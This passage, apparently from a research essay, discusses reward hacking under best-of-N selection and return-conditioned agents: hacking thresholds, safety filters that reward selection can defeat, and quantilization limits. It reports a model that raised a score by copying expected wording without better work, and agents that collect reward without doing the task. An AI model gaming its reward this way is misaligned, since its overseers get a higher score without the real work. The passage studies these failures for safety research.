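Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the *hacking threshold*. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the number of samples or the tilt strength that reaches it. In experiments, stopping at this point worked significantly better than ordinary best-of-N sampling. However, HedgeTune needs examples with both proxy and true scores, so people still have to supply reliable judgements. Choosing κ also requires such judgements, because we cannot tell from the recorded rewards alone where true performance starts to fall.

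An imperfect reward does not always cause a decline, although the title of their main theorem includes the word "inevitability". *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the proxy always exceeds the true reward by the same amount. This proxy still ranks every answer correctly, so picking the highest score does no harm. The danger comes from errors that favour particular kinds of behaviour.

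The same paper describes an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which changing a model's instructions raised its "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording, and its precision in identifying defects did not improve. The experiment clearly shows a higher score without better work, but it compares only two sets of instructions and does not measure how performance changes with the strength of optimisation.

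A safety filter may not remove the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies programs that discard answers a learned safety model rejects, then choose the remaining answer with the highest reward. The filter sometimes accepts unsafe answers, and choosing by reward can make them more likely to be selected. For example, if one in 1,000 accepted answers is unsafe and unsafe answers always have higher rewards than safe ones, choosing the highest-reward answer out of 100 accepted ones selects an unsafe answer about 9.5% of the time.

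### How much protection the data provide

One reply to these worries is that a return-conditioned agent stays close to recorded behaviour. If its predictions are exact, it never takes an action that the data policy never took, and the limits above restrict how much more often it takes rare actions than that policy did. Safety Hacking supports the general idea. It finds that controlling how far selection moves from the original model limits how much selection amplifies unsafe answers.

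*When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this to work when people supply the demonstrations. A designer may forget to penalise some failures, but should not overlook the mistakes that demonstrators often make. The reward then discourages the common failures, and the limit on amplification caps how much more likely the rare ones can become.

The argument is weaker for data from agents that learned by trial and error. Such an agent may have found a way to collect reward without doing the task, then repeated it thousands of times. These episodes would have some of the highest recorded returns, so a tilt would favour them, and staying close to the data would offer little protection.

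Real networks also give some probability to actions outside the data, and a strong tilt magnifies small errors in their forecasts. The limits still hold relative to the network's own probabilities, but these may not match how people or agents acted in the data.

To match the worst-case limit of a 10% quantilizer, the strength of the tilt, κ, can be at most 2.3. This may still be enough to improve behaviour, since a tilt equivalent to κ = 2 nearly doubled the HalfCheetah score for Piché and colleagues. However, their program did not sample from the tilted forecast, so the worst-case limit of 7.4 for κ = 2 does not apply to it. An agent that did sample would be protected by that limit, but might lose some of the improvement.
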